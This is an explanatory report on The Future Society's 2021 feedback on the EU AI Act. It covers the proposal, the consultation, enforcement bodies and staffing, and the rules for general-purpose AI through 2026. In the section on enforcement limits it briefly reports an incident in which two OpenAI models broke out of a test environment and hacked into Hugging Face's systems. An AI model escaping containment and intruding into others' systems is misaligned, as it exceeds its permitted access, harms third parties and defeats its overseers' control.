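# The Future Society's 2021 feedback on the European Commission's AI Act proposal

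## The 2021 proposal and The Future Society's response

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the draft on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then had to agree on a final text. The Council settled its negotiating position in December 2022, and Parliament followed in June 2023. The two reached a deal that December, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

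The Future Society (TFS), a nonprofit that works on AI governance, responded to the 2021 draft with a paper called "Trust in Excellence & Excellence in Trust". The title reworks "A European approach to excellence and trust", the subtitle of the Commission's February 2020 White Paper, the policy document that preceded the draft law. TFS wanted the EU to build up its capacity to govern AI, to make the rules responsive to wider trends, and to stop untrustworthy products from driving out good ones.

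### What the Commission proposed

The 2021 proposal sorted uses of AI by risk. It banned a short list of practices, including social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. A system was high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that EU law already subjected to outside checks, such as a medical device or lift, or if it served a purpose within one of eight sensitive areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, policing, migration, and the courts. For a third group, which included chatbots and deepfakes, the only duty was to tell people that they were dealing with AI. The proposal placed no new obligations on other systems, though the Commission encouraged voluntary codes of conduct.

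The proposal placed nearly all its obligations on providers of high-risk systems. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Providers would have to run a risk management process, control the quality of their training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and reach suitable levels of accuracy and security. They would also have to show that a system met these requirements before selling it. For most systems in the eight areas, providers would carry out that check themselves.

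*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) traces the Act's approach to the New Legislative Framework, the common scheme in European product safety law under which manufacturers of toys, machines and many other products demonstrate that their goods are safe. Under that scheme, a manufacturer declares what a product is for, and the hazards of that use determine what it has to prove. The Commission applied this idea to software through the "intended purpose", the use that the provider specifies in a system's instructions, sales material and documentation. A provider's duties therefore depended largely on how it described its own product. For example, the same text-sorting program would be high-risk if its provider sold it for screening job applicants, but would carry almost no duties if sold for sorting customer emails.

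Under the proposal, "users" (the people or bodies using a system, called "deployers" in the final Act) had lighter duties than providers. They had to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. A user who changed the intended purpose of a high-risk system took over the provider's obligations.

Member states would enforce the rules, each naming national authorities to monitor the market. A European Artificial Intelligence Board would advise the Commission and help the authorities act consistently, but it could not fine or inspect anyone. Its members would be national supervisors and the EU's data protection supervisor. The Commission could add uses to the high-risk list without a new law, but only within the eight areas. The proposal did not include the AI Office, the part of the Commission that now supervises general-purpose models.

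### The consultation

"Have your say" is the Commission's website for public comment. Once the Commission has adopted a legislative proposal, anyone may submit feedback there, with or without an attached paper, for at least eight weeks. The Commission publishes the submissions, summarises them, and presents the summary to Parliament and the Council. No one is required to answer a submission or act on it. Comments at this stage come too late to change the Commission's draft, so they matter only if someone takes them up in the negotiations that follow.

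The feedback period for the AI Act stayed open longer than first announced. CEPIS's *Have your say* (2021), a notice from a federation of informatics societies, gave 30 June 2021 as the closing date. According to the legal news site JD Supra, feedback closed on 6 August 2021 with 304 responses. The Commission usually extends the period until a proposal is available in all the EU's languages, which probably explains the delay. The digital rights network EDRi (2021) filed its response three days before the period closed.

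*AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023) analyses the earlier consultation on the White Paper, which drew 1,216 contributions between 20 February and 14 June 2020. This larger figure is sometimes associated with the Act, but there was no draft law to comment on at the time.

### The Future Society in 2021

TFS began in 2014 as an incubator at the Harvard Kennedy School and later became an independent nonprofit based in Boston, according to InfluenceWatch's *The Future Society*, a profile that draws largely on tax returns and the organisation's own pages. Nicolas Miailhe was its founder and president. In an undated description on the job site Idealist, TFS said it offered research, convening and "advisory services", and cited the AI governance roundtables it had organised at the World Government Summit in 2018 and 2019.

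The Future Society (TFS) was a small organisation, with 2021 revenue of $755,388 according to InfluenceWatch, of which $636,227 came from contributions and $119,161 from services. InfluenceWatch also reports that TFS disclosed two grants for that year in the EU's lobbying register, €101,592 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and €74,075 from the Minderoo Foundation. If the grants and the revenue reported on its tax return cover the same twelve months, those two funders supplied about a quarter of its income.

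TFS had a presence in Europe before the draft appeared. It joined the EU's register in September 2018, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society*. Dun & Bradstreet's *The Future Society MTÜ* dates an Estonian association of the same name, now in liquidation, to 8 March 2021, about six weeks before the Commission published its proposal. A Utrecht University course page, *Readings for 2024-03-11 in the AI Module* (2024), describes the TFS that sent feedback to the Commission as "registered in Estonia", so the feedback may well have been submitted in the Estonian association's name.

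Nicolas Moës seems the most likely person to have led the European work. He is an economist who had earlier worked at the Brussels think tank Bruegel and who now directs TFS. A conference biography, SCAI's *Nicolas MOES* (2025), credits him with following EU legislation on AI and being active on the drafting of the Act, but it doesn't give his post in 2021 or connect him with this paper. The paper's argument about lemons markets comes from economics, but this is weak evidence that he wrote it, since a non-economist could have made the same argument.

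The organisation's later funding and focus are a poor guide to its position in 2021. By 2023 its budget had grown to almost €2 million, including €365,000 that LobbyFacts lists as coming from the Future of Life Institute, a larger nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. By then TFS described itself as focusing on the research and development of advanced AI systems.

### What survives of the paper

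A search found no copy of the full paper, so the following account of its contents relies on passages quoted in a reading note from the Utrecht course. The note, *Literature note on "Trust in Excellence & Excellence in Trust"*, reproduces three headings and one passage under each, from pages 4, 5 and 7. Its label dates the paper to 2021 and credits it to TFS, with no individual authors.

This paper is probably the text that TFS submitted to the Commission. According to the course's reading list, TFS submitted feedback on the Act. The list links to that feedback and assigns it to a student for a literature note like the one on this paper. It does not give the submission's title, but it summarises one suggestion, that governance should remain responsive to technological trends, which closely matches the paper's second heading. A companion note on a different response, *FLI Position Paper on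 the EU AI Act*, includes a link to that response on the Commission's site under initiative 12527, the consultation's file number. The note on the TFS paper has no such reference. If this is the submitted text, TFS submitted it between 21 April and 6 August 2021, but the exact day is unknown.

Under the first heading, "Invest in Smart Governance Capabilities for AI and the Digital Single Market", TFS welcomed the proposed Board and the regulatory sandboxes (schemes for testing AI under a regulator's supervision) but argued that the field would need strong public capacity. Under the second, "Ensure Governance is Adaptive and Responsive to Macro-trends", TFS complained that rules built around intended purpose miss the wider effects of a fast-moving technology. Under the third, "Avoid a 'Lemons Market' by Fostering Trustworthy Market Dynamics", TFS proposed keeping the regulatory burden on those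 who know most, so that buyers who cannot judge quality do not reward poor products.

The note mixes quotations from TFS with commentary, and the two are not equally reliable. In the third passage, TFS refers only to "those with the most information available". The commentary identifies these parties as AI providers and developers, which is a natural interpretation, but the quotation does not confirm it. The only concrete measure on record, which comes from the reading list, is to improve the flow of information between national and European institutions and to systematically collect and analyze incident reports from member states.

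### Did lawmakers use it?

No lawmaker in the available record cites the paper or credits it with a change to the text. LobbyFacts lists seven meetings between TFS and top-level Commission officials, none of them in 2021. The first two entries, both for 24 August 2022, list the same official and the same subject, strategic foresight, and are probably a single meeting. The first meeting listed as being about the AI Act took place on 6 October 2023. Two more followed that November, within weeks of the final deal, and two in 2024 dealt with implementing the Act. TFS evidently had access to senior officials late in the process, but we can infer little from this about the effect of a paper it had written more than two years earlier.

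The absence of a recorded meeting is also weak evidence that TFS had no influence. The Commission's list covers commissioners, their cabinets and directors-general, but not the lower-level staff who do much of the work on a file. Transparency International EU found that far fewer lobby meetings were published before the disclosure rules changed, and conceded that its earlier analyses "could only cover the tip of the iceberg". A phrase borrowed from TFS in one of Parliament's amendments, or a claim of success in one of TFS's annual reports, would be stronger evidence of influence than any meeting, and either could exist without a meeting appearing in the registers.

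TFS does not appear to have claimed credit for shaping the Act. Its statement of 30 January 2024, *TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act*, praised the new AI Office, the rules for general-purpose models and the coordinating role of the Board, all of which bear some relation to what TFS had wanted in 2021. The statement does not mention the 2021 paper, but the omission is not very significant, because an appeal to governments to approve a law is an unlikely place to claim credit for it.

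What remains is resemblance, and it is tempting to make too much of it. Suppose that TFS recommended something in 2021 and that the final Act contains it. The match supports a claim of influence only to the extent that it would have been less likely had TFS never written. In terms of probability, the odds that the paper had an effect should rise by the ratio

P(match | the paper had an effect) / P(match | it had none).

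Where the law would probably have contained the provision anyway, this ratio is close to one and the match is worth almost nothing.

For much of the paper, the ratio looks close to one. The Board and the sandboxes were already in the Commission's draft, so TFS's support isn't needed to explain why they survived. Adaptability was a common request. The Utrecht reading list records that Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, writing from Cambridge in the same consultation, wanted more room to change the lists of restricted and high-risk systems (*Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*, 2021). EDRi wanted the Act to be "future proof". In March 2022, Future of Life Institute's *Future Proofing The AI Act* covered a good part of the same ground, with chapters on general-purpose systems, regulatory flexibility, sandboxes, the AI Board and public sector capacity.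 The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Ada in Europe* dates the institute's first call for regulating foundation models, the large models on which many products rest, to early 2022. TFS wrote before these last two, which is necessary for influence but far from sufficient.

Advances in language models are another possible explanation for the new provisions on general-purpose AI. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* attributes the provisions to these advances, because the models risked falling outside a scheme designed for products with a specific purpose. Legislators could have noticed this problem as ChatGPT spread from late 2022, even without a consultation response.

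Even shared wording can be misleading evidence of influence. In comments on the draft, due in October 2021 and preserved in a Council of the European Union working paper, one delegation asked for an approach in which innovation and trustworthiness are "two sides of the same coin". This closely resembles the title of the TFS paper, but it is just as close to the 2020 White Paper, from which both could have taken the idea.

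A match would be stronger evidence of influence if the recommendation were unusual and the law adopted it in some detail. The suggestion about incident reports comes closest, but the Commission's draft already required providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. TFS's own contribution would be the idea of pooling those reports across member states and analysing them.

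## Governance bodies and the capacity to enforce

TFS's first recommendation was that the EU invest in "smart governance capabilities". In the short passage that survives, TFS did not specify staff numbers, a budget or particular expertise, or propose a new body. The only recorded measure related to structure concerns sharing information and analysing incident reports. The word "Invest" in the heading suggests that TFS discussed funding in the full paper, but this is a guess.

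It is also unclear what TFS meant by capacity. It gave the Board and the sandboxes as examples of "governance capabilities", which makes a capability a kind of institution. But it then said that the field would need "a strong & effective governance capacity", as though the institutions alone might not supply it. The ambiguity matters when comparing the feedback with the final law, because the EU has since created several institutions and has found it much harder to staff them than to set them up.

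### Powers without people

Enforcement requires an institution with legal powers, such as the right to demand documents or impose fines. That institution also needs people with the right skills, money to pay them, and enough access to the AI to check what a company has told them.

Suppose a national authority suspects that a program for screening job applicants unfairly rejects older people. Under the 2021 proposal, it could demand the provider's documentation, its training and testing data and, where necessary, the source code. But if nobody at the authority can tell whether the test data resemble real applicants, or whether good overall accuracy hides poor accuracy for people over fifty, the authority cannot establish a breach even with all of this material. Doubling the maximum fine would not help. The demand still has some value because a provider may discover faults while writing the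 documentation, but the provider has less reason to look for them if it expects no competent reader.

A team can also have skills but no powers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has considerable expertise but depends on developers to grant it access.

The Commission's 2021 draft required member states to give their authorities adequate money and staff, including people with an in-depth understanding of AI, data, fundamental rights and safety risks. The Commission estimated that this would take between 1 and 25 full-time posts per member state, depending on what each country already had, or 27 to 675 posts across all 27 countries. The low end depends on existing regulators absorbing nearly all the work. That is hard to reconcile with the range of expertise the draft required, since one person is unlikely to have all of it.

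The Commission planned to spend even less on itself. The draft's financial annex, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2021)206* (2024), lists staff costs of €0.76 million a year for the responsible department, enough for about five officials at roughly €150,000 each.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based group that studies automated decision-making, addressed this weakness more directly than TFS did in any surviving passage. *Draft AI Act*, AlgorithmWatch's summary of its submission to the same consultation, asked lawmakers to clarify who was responsible for enforcement and called for the enforcing bodies to be independent, adequately resourced, and expert in both technology and fundamental rights. TFS's surviving passages do not mention independence or rights expertise. AlgorithmWatch also wanted people outside government to be able to check AI systems, through legally binding access to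 data for public interest research and affordable remedies for people affected by automated decisions. This would spare a small regulator some of the work of finding faults, although someone would still have to act on them.

### How the bodies changed

In its December 2022 position, the Council kept the AI Board, gave it more autonomy and added a permanent subgroup where industry, researchers and civil society could give their views. Under the same position, the Commission would set up a central pool of independent experts if the Board requested one. Member states remained responsible for enforcement.

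In Parliament, the two lead negotiators initially went much further, proposing to replace the Board with an AI Office that would have its own legal personality, funding and staff, according to DIGITAL SME's *The case for an EU AI Agency*. DIGITAL SME, an alliance of small technology firms, welcomed the idea. It had already gathered 60 signatures from companies and business associations for a letter whose requests included a Board with a wider mandate. Support for a stronger European body therefore came from businesses as well as campaigners.

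Amendments in February 2023 reduced the proposed office's role mainly to supporting national authorities and coordinating their work. The position Parliament adopted that June kept the office's independence and legal personality but still left most enforcement to national authorities.

The final Act kept the name of Parliament's proposed AI Office but little of its design. The AI Office is part of the Commission and has no legal personality, so it is less independent than the body Parliament wanted. It is also considerably more powerful, because the Commission can act through it directly against the companies that develop general-purpose models. Lawmakers also kept the Board and created an advisory forum for industry, academia and civil society, as well as a scientific panel of independent experts who advise the AI Office and can alert it to serious risks from particular models.

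| | 2021 proposal | Council position | Parliament position | Final Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central body | Advisory AI Board | AI Board with more autonomy | Independent AI Office | AI Office inside the Commission, plus AI Board |
| Outside expertise | No standing body | Pool of experts if the Board asks; stakeholder subgroup | Advisory forum | Scientific panel and advisory forum |
| Sandboxes | Optional | Optional | At least one per member state | At least one per member state, alone or shared |
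| Highest fine | €30 million or 6% of turnover | €30 million or 6% | €40 million or 7% | €35 million or 7% |

The increase in severity shown in the last row is slightly misleading because the highest fine is for prohibited practices. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum fine fell from €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover in the 2021 proposal to €15 million or 3% in the final Act.

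The Future Society (TFS) welcomed the result in a January 2024 statement, calling the whole arrangement "scientifically-rigorous, adaptive and collaborative". It singled out the panel of independent experts, which it expected to develop methods for evaluating the most capable systems, and the forum for bringing in diverse views. TFS praised the institutions and their mandates but did not mention how many people the AI Office would employ or what it would cost, although its own first recommendation in 2021 had been to invest. The statement was an appeal for approval, so TFS had good reason not to dwell on gaps. It also could not have judged the AI Office's performance, because the Commission had formally decided to create the office only six days earlier.

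### The Commission's new powers

The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the AI Office has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026) sets out the steps it can take in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The office can first demand documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough, or if the scientific panel raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can require access to the model, including its source code. Finally, it can require the provider to comply with the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent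 company.

In May, Christoph asked whether the AI Office would use information requests routinely or only in emergencies. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models that pose systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models). Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, had found the office "very cooperative" until then and read the requests as a sign that it now expected companies to be ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers, and companies that build products on other firms' models.

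Recruitment will not remove every limit on enforcement, as an incident in July showed. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was doubtful that the Commission could have acted even with its new powers in force. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post.

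The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, further widened the office's responsibilities. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The AI Office alone now supervises many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as a company's chatbot running on its own model. The office also supervises AI within the very large online platforms and search engines that the EU's Digital Services Act covers. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists the exceptions, including AI in regulated products, certain high-risk systems, and systems used in law enforcement, border management, finance and the courts.

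According to the European Parliament's summary of the Omnibus, the Commission "will allocate adequate human, financial and technical resources" to the office, but the summary includes no figure. Member states had a similar duty towards their own authorities from the first draft onwards, and their record (described below) is a reason not to rely too heavily on the word "adequate".

### How many people do the work

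Published staff figures for the AI Office vary because they count different things. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Parliament in 2026 that the office had more than 140 staff. More than 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan put the unit that evaluates frontier models at 36 people in July. The difference may come from vacancies or from who counts as staff.

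The figure of 140 is a poor measure of enforcement capacity. An earlier European Commission count gave six units and more than 125 staff, and at least one of those units, "Excellence in AI and Robotics", exists mainly to promote the technology. A better measure is the combined staff of the two units that handle compliance and the risks of advanced models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 staff in these two units, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. The 71 staff are about fourteen times the number the Commission budgeted for itself in 2021. However, the job is also much larger now, because the original draft gave the Commission no general-purpose models to supervise.

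Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that these two units needed at least 200 people, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Their 71 staff are just over a third of that number, and the 2027 recruitment would raise the share to a little over half. Christoph cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Both figures are judgements made without any experience of enforcement.

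The AI Office also has less funding, with €46.5 million against the £100 million the UK institute started with, according to Transformer. This common comparison is not quite fair, because the institute spends its money on testing and research and has no law to enforce. But the two bodies compete for the same specialists, and Transformer found that at least two of the AI Office's staff had moved to the institute in 2025.

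The office can also draw on a scientific panel for help with evaluations. The panel's 60 members began two-year terms in June 2026, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape*. This partly solves the problem of the unread documents, but part-time advisers cannot run a caseload. Voss was still dissatisfied in the autumn. He said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and blamed the Commission's working methods, which he considered too slow for the technology, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

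### National authorities and sandboxes

National authorities are still responsible for most high-risk systems, but these institutions are incomplete. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the appointments, found most of them behind schedule a week before the deadline. By March 2026 only eight had notified the Commission of a single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Countries that had not done so may still have authorities at work, since some had identified theirs in draft laws that they had yet to pass. But a body without a legal mandate cannot demand documents.

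The Omnibus has made these delays less damaging for now. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems in the listed areas from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. National authorities therefore have at least sixteen more months before most of their work begins. They could use that time to recruit, though governments that missed one deadline may treat the postponement as a reason to delay further.

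Sandboxes have followed much the same course. The final Act required each member state to have one running by 2 August 2026, alone or jointly with others, but the Omnibus postponed the deadline. Spain started early, admitting twelve high-risk systems to a pilot in 2025. A reliable count of the sandboxes open in late 2026 is hard to find, and it would be of little use without information about who staffs them. Officials need expertise before a sandbox can help them build more, because they have to understand a product well enough to advise the firm testing it.

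### Should there be a central regulator?

The argument for centralising is strongest for general-purpose models. A handful of companies sell the same models in every member state, so a national regulator would know little that its neighbours don't. Few people are qualified to evaluate these models, and 27 authorities would be competing to hire them. Christoph also cites the EU's data protection law, which national authorities enforce unevenly and in some cases without enough resources.

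The case against central enforcement is that much of the harm the Act addresses depends on how people use AI in a particular setting. Financial supervisors already understand lending and medical device regulators understand clinical evidence, but a central office would have to acquire this knowledge in every field, and in two dozen languages. The Omnibus exceptions for finance, border management and the courts fit this reasoning, though they probably also reflect governments' reluctance to let Brussels supervise their police and judges.

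Another objection is political: if one body has sole responsibility and decides to hold back, no one else can step in. Uuk summarises reporting by the *New York Times* that the Commission's leaders had yet to decide whether to step up AI regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical downsides. That hesitation could affect an AI Office inside the Commission in a way that it would not affect 27 separate authorities. In 2021, AlgorithmWatch raised the related concern that harmonised European rules could lead to less scrutiny of some systems, and it wanted member states to keep the right to add requirements.

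These objections are reasons not to give a central body all enforcement, and the Act does not do so. They are weaker against central supervision of the models themselves, where local knowledge matters little. The political objection does apply there, and the independent agency that Parliament's negotiators first proposed would have partly answered it. The agency would also have taken longer to set up than an office within the Commission, and would have had to recruit from the same small pool of experts.

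## General-purpose AI and rules tied to intended purpose

The Future Society (TFS) thought the rules in the 2021 proposal were too narrow. It wrote that the Act could not cope with the speed of technological change or with AI's "macro-implications", because a focus on intended purpose "inherently constrains governance mostly to the immediate micro-level interactions" between a system and its surroundings (p. 5, quoted in the Utrecht literature note).

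TFS's reason supports only one of its two complaints. Tying duties to a declared use may well leave out effects that spread beyond that use, but it does not make a law slow to adapt. It may even help the law last, since "screening job applicants" describes a program from 2021 and one from 2026 equally well. How fast the rules can change depends on who can amend the list of uses and how easily.

None of the surviving passages mentions general-purpose AI (GPAI), meaning AI that can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. At most, the objection to rules based on intended purpose implies it. Such rules are obviously hard to apply to a system with no particular purpose, but TFS could equally have been thinking of the combined effect of many narrow systems, such as the algorithms that rank posts on social media. In *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*, a blueprint for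 regulating general-purpose models published in September 2023, TFS said it had been researching the subject "for the past two years". That would mean the work began at about the time the consultation closed, so it doesn't settle whether TFS had GPAI in mind when it wrote the feedback.

### The argument and two test cases

With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Under the 2021 proposal, the duties attached to an AI system depend mainly on its intended purpose.
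2. Some AI systems have no single intended purpose.
3. Some harms build up across many uses, each of which is nearly harmless.
4. Therefore, rules that deal with one use at a time will miss some of the harm AI does.

Premise 1 and something close to premise 3 are in the quoted passage. Premise 2 is the addition that brings in general-purpose AI.

Premise 1 is correct. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, show that intended purpose determined not only whether a system was high-risk, but also how accurate it had to be, how long the provider had to keep its logs, and how much testing was enough. Premise 2 was already true when the Commission published its draft, because OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model with no intended purpose in the Act's sense, in June 2020. Boine and Rolnick think the Commission overlooked such models because it kept the approach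 of its White Paper, which reflected earlier debates about biased statistical software. One of the best-known examples was COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Researchers have since reproduced COMPAS scores with a general language model, so a model that wasn't designed for the courts can do the same job.

Suppose a small company builds a recruitment tool on someone else's language model. The 2021 proposal lists recruitment as high-risk and treats the company that sells the tool as its provider, with all the duties that follow. But the company may know too little about the data behind the model to meet those duties. If the model is biased against older workers, the same bias will also appear in products that are not high-risk, such as a program that helps people write cover letters. A regulator could fix the recruitment tool and leave the bias in the other products.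 The case therefore supports the conclusion, but only for faults that products inherit from a shared model.

Suppose ten thousand firms use language models to draft letters and summarise documents, and each decides not to replace one junior clerk who leaves, so ten thousand entry-level jobs disappear. None of these uses is high-risk, because the employment category covers decisions about applicants and workers, not the replacement of their work by software. Premise 3 clearly holds here, but regulating the underlying model would not help much either. The model has no defect that testing could reveal, and a more accurate model would probably displace more clerks. The one concrete measure on record from TFS, collecting and analysing incident reports, would not detect the change because there is no incident to report. Governments would need labour statistics and employment policy, which lie outside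 a product safety law.

Clarke and colleagues, Cambridge-based researchers who answered the same consultation, gave an example that falls between these two. A digital assistant might steer its users towards certain products or ideologies, with a negligible effect on each person but a large one on markets or elections. Here the provider makes a design choice that a regulator could examine, so a provider with a duty to assess harm to society would have something specific to assess. The researchers also conceded that regulation is not always the right tool for long-term social problems. TFS may have had the same reservation, since it used the word "governance", which is broader than regulation.

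### Why use still matters

Defenders of the Commission's design can reply that risk depends on use. For example, a model that invents facts is dangerous when it assesses asylum claims but harmless when it writes limericks. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024), a guide from a privacy professionals' association, says that general-purpose AI cannot be given a single risk category because its risk depends on context.

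Boine and Rolnick criticize the design, but they supply good evidence for this reply. The Act's data rules require a high-risk system's training data to suit the people it will be used on, and the developer of a general model doesn't know who they will be. Boine and Rolnick compare the problem with geotextiles, the synthetic fabrics that engineers use to reinforce or drain ground. A manufacturer must follow one European standard if the fabric is for roads and another if it is for dams. Separate standards are manageable for a few known uses, but not for thousands of unknown ones.

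The reply is a good reason not to apply the high-risk rules unchanged to general models, but it does little to justify exempting their developers from all duties. A developer can document how it trained a model, test it for dangerous abilities and protect it from theft without knowing how customers will use it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, instead proposed assessing risk by a system's "reasonably foreseeable purpose" rather than its intended one, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* (2022). This would stop providers from avoiding their duties by describing a product narrowly. But almost every high-risk use of a general-purpose model is foreseeable, so the test would classify nearly all such models as high-risk and bring back the problem that Boine and Rolnick describe.

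### What others asked for in 2021

Two other submissions were more specific than anything that survives from TFS. Clarke and colleagues named GPT-3 and MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, and warned that the draft left a loophole because it did not make clear which company had to meet the requirements when one adapted another's general model for legal or medical decisions. They urged the Commission to settle this before such models dominated the market.

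They also proposed letting the Commission add high-risk uses outside the eight listed areas, which would require deleting only one line from Article 7, and add systems that threatened substantial harm to society. They wanted the AI Board to be able to propose changes to the annexes, and the Commission to review them on a fixed schedule. They also wanted a European database of AI safety incidents, an idea close to the TFS suggestion on incident reports, and mentioned that the EU's public database of AI systems might one day record the computing power used in training.

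The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* on 4 August 2021, two days before the consultation closed. A Utrecht literature note on the paper reports that FLI also cited GPT-3's tendency to associate Muslims with violence, and called for a risk assessment covering "all of an AI system's intended uses" as well as foreseeable misuse. Like TFS and the Cambridge group, FLI was concerned about harm to society that is barely visible in individual cases. Its most radical proposal was to let the AI Board change the Act "on its own and without restrictions". EU law would not have allowed this, because under the treaties only the legislature can change the essential parts of a law.

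In these accounts, FLI and the Cambridge researchers both focused on uses. FLI wanted providers to assess more of them, and the Cambridge researchers wanted to know who was responsible for the high-risk ones. Neither proposed the approach the EU eventually adopted, a separate set of duties for models regardless of use. TFS's objection was more fundamental because it questioned the concept of intended purpose itself, but TFS is not on record as proposing a replacement.

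### From exemption to a separate chapter

The member states first responded by accepting premise 2 but drawing the opposite conclusion from it. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council's negotiations, proposed a new Article 52a. Under an accompanying recital, general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose", so a developer could place one on the market without triggering the Act's requirements. A company that put such a system to a high-risk use, or built it into a high-risk product, would become the provider and take on all the duties.

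After taking over the chair, France reversed this in May 2022 with Articles 4a to 4c. Developers of general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk uses would have to meet most of the high-risk requirements, including risk management, data governance and technical documentation. They could avoid these requirements by excluding high-risk uses in their instructions. Boine and Rolnick expected developers to do so, since the list of high-risk uses was short and specific.

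The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*, also from May 2022, contains proposals numbered 4a to 4c, but the wording is FLI's own and the proposals are considerably stricter. FLI wanted every developer of a general-purpose system to meet the accuracy and security requirements in full and the other requirements as far as possible. Developers would also have to keep checking for new risks and undergo an outside assessment before sale. FLI offered no exemption for developers who disclaimed high-risk uses.

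TFS itself called for such duties that autumn, when it and nine other organisations, including FLI and EDRi, signed *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022), a letter to members of the European Parliament dated 25 October. The signatories wanted developers of general-purpose systems to meet all the high-risk requirements before release, however they made their systems available. The letter is much better evidence of TFS's views on general-purpose AI than the 2021 paper. The reply above also applies to the letter, though, because some of those requirements make little sense until someone has chosen a use. The signatories did leave use-specific checks to the companies deploying the systems.

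Member states agreed on the text of the Council position in November 2022, and ministers formally adopted it in December. The Council kept the principle that some high-risk duties should apply to general-purpose systems, but the Commission would first have to consult, study the likely impact and adopt a further legal act specifying how the duties applied.

In June 2023, Parliament instead adopted a text whose Article 28b placed duties directly on the developers of "foundation models", whatever the model's purpose. It defined these as models trained on broad data and designed for general output. Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, rights, the environment and democracy, involve independent experts in testing, limit energy use, and register their models. Those whose models generated text or images would also have to guard against illegal output and summarise their use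 of copyrighted training data. Boine and Rolnick considered Parliament's approach a clear improvement but doubted that developers could comply with all of it. For example, it required "appropriate levels" of predictability, and nobody knew how to make such models predictable.

Several governments, including those of France, Germany and Italy, resisted Parliament's approach in the final negotiations. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes the rules for general-purpose AI as among the most controversial issues and reports that a 36-hour session ended in a deal on 8 December 2023.

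The result was a separate chapter, Articles 51 to 56, with two levels of duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it. The provider must also supply documentation to the authorities on request and to companies that build on the model, though most open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, test it with simulated attacks, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that put it in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

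A common rule of thumb gives a sense of this scale:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments). Training it therefore took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. The provider of GPT-3, the model that worried respondents in 2021, would have only the basic duties today unless the Commission designated the model as a systemic risk on other grounds.

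### Did ChatGPT cause the change?

Boine and Rolnick write in their introduction that policymakers saw the gap after ChatGPT's release and then decided to add provisions on general-purpose AI, but their own chronology contradicts this. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a year after Article 52a, five weeks after the letter that TFS signed and, by Boine and Rolnick's count, five days after the Council had settled its text. ChatGPT therefore cannot have caused the Slovenian draft, the French one or the Council position.

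ChatGPT could still have shaped the position of Parliament, the only institution yet to adopt one. By January 2023, it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. The Council had put off the details, but Parliament wrote a full set of duties for models. Public attention is a good explanation for this difference, although campaigners were also pressing hard. In April 2023, the AI Now Institute and other researchers published a brief, with more than 50 signatories, against exempting general-purpose AI. Palaskas's *General-Purpose AI regulation*, a study based on documents, a survey and interviews, reports preliminary findings that members of Parliament drew on civil society's input when they argued for duties on developers.

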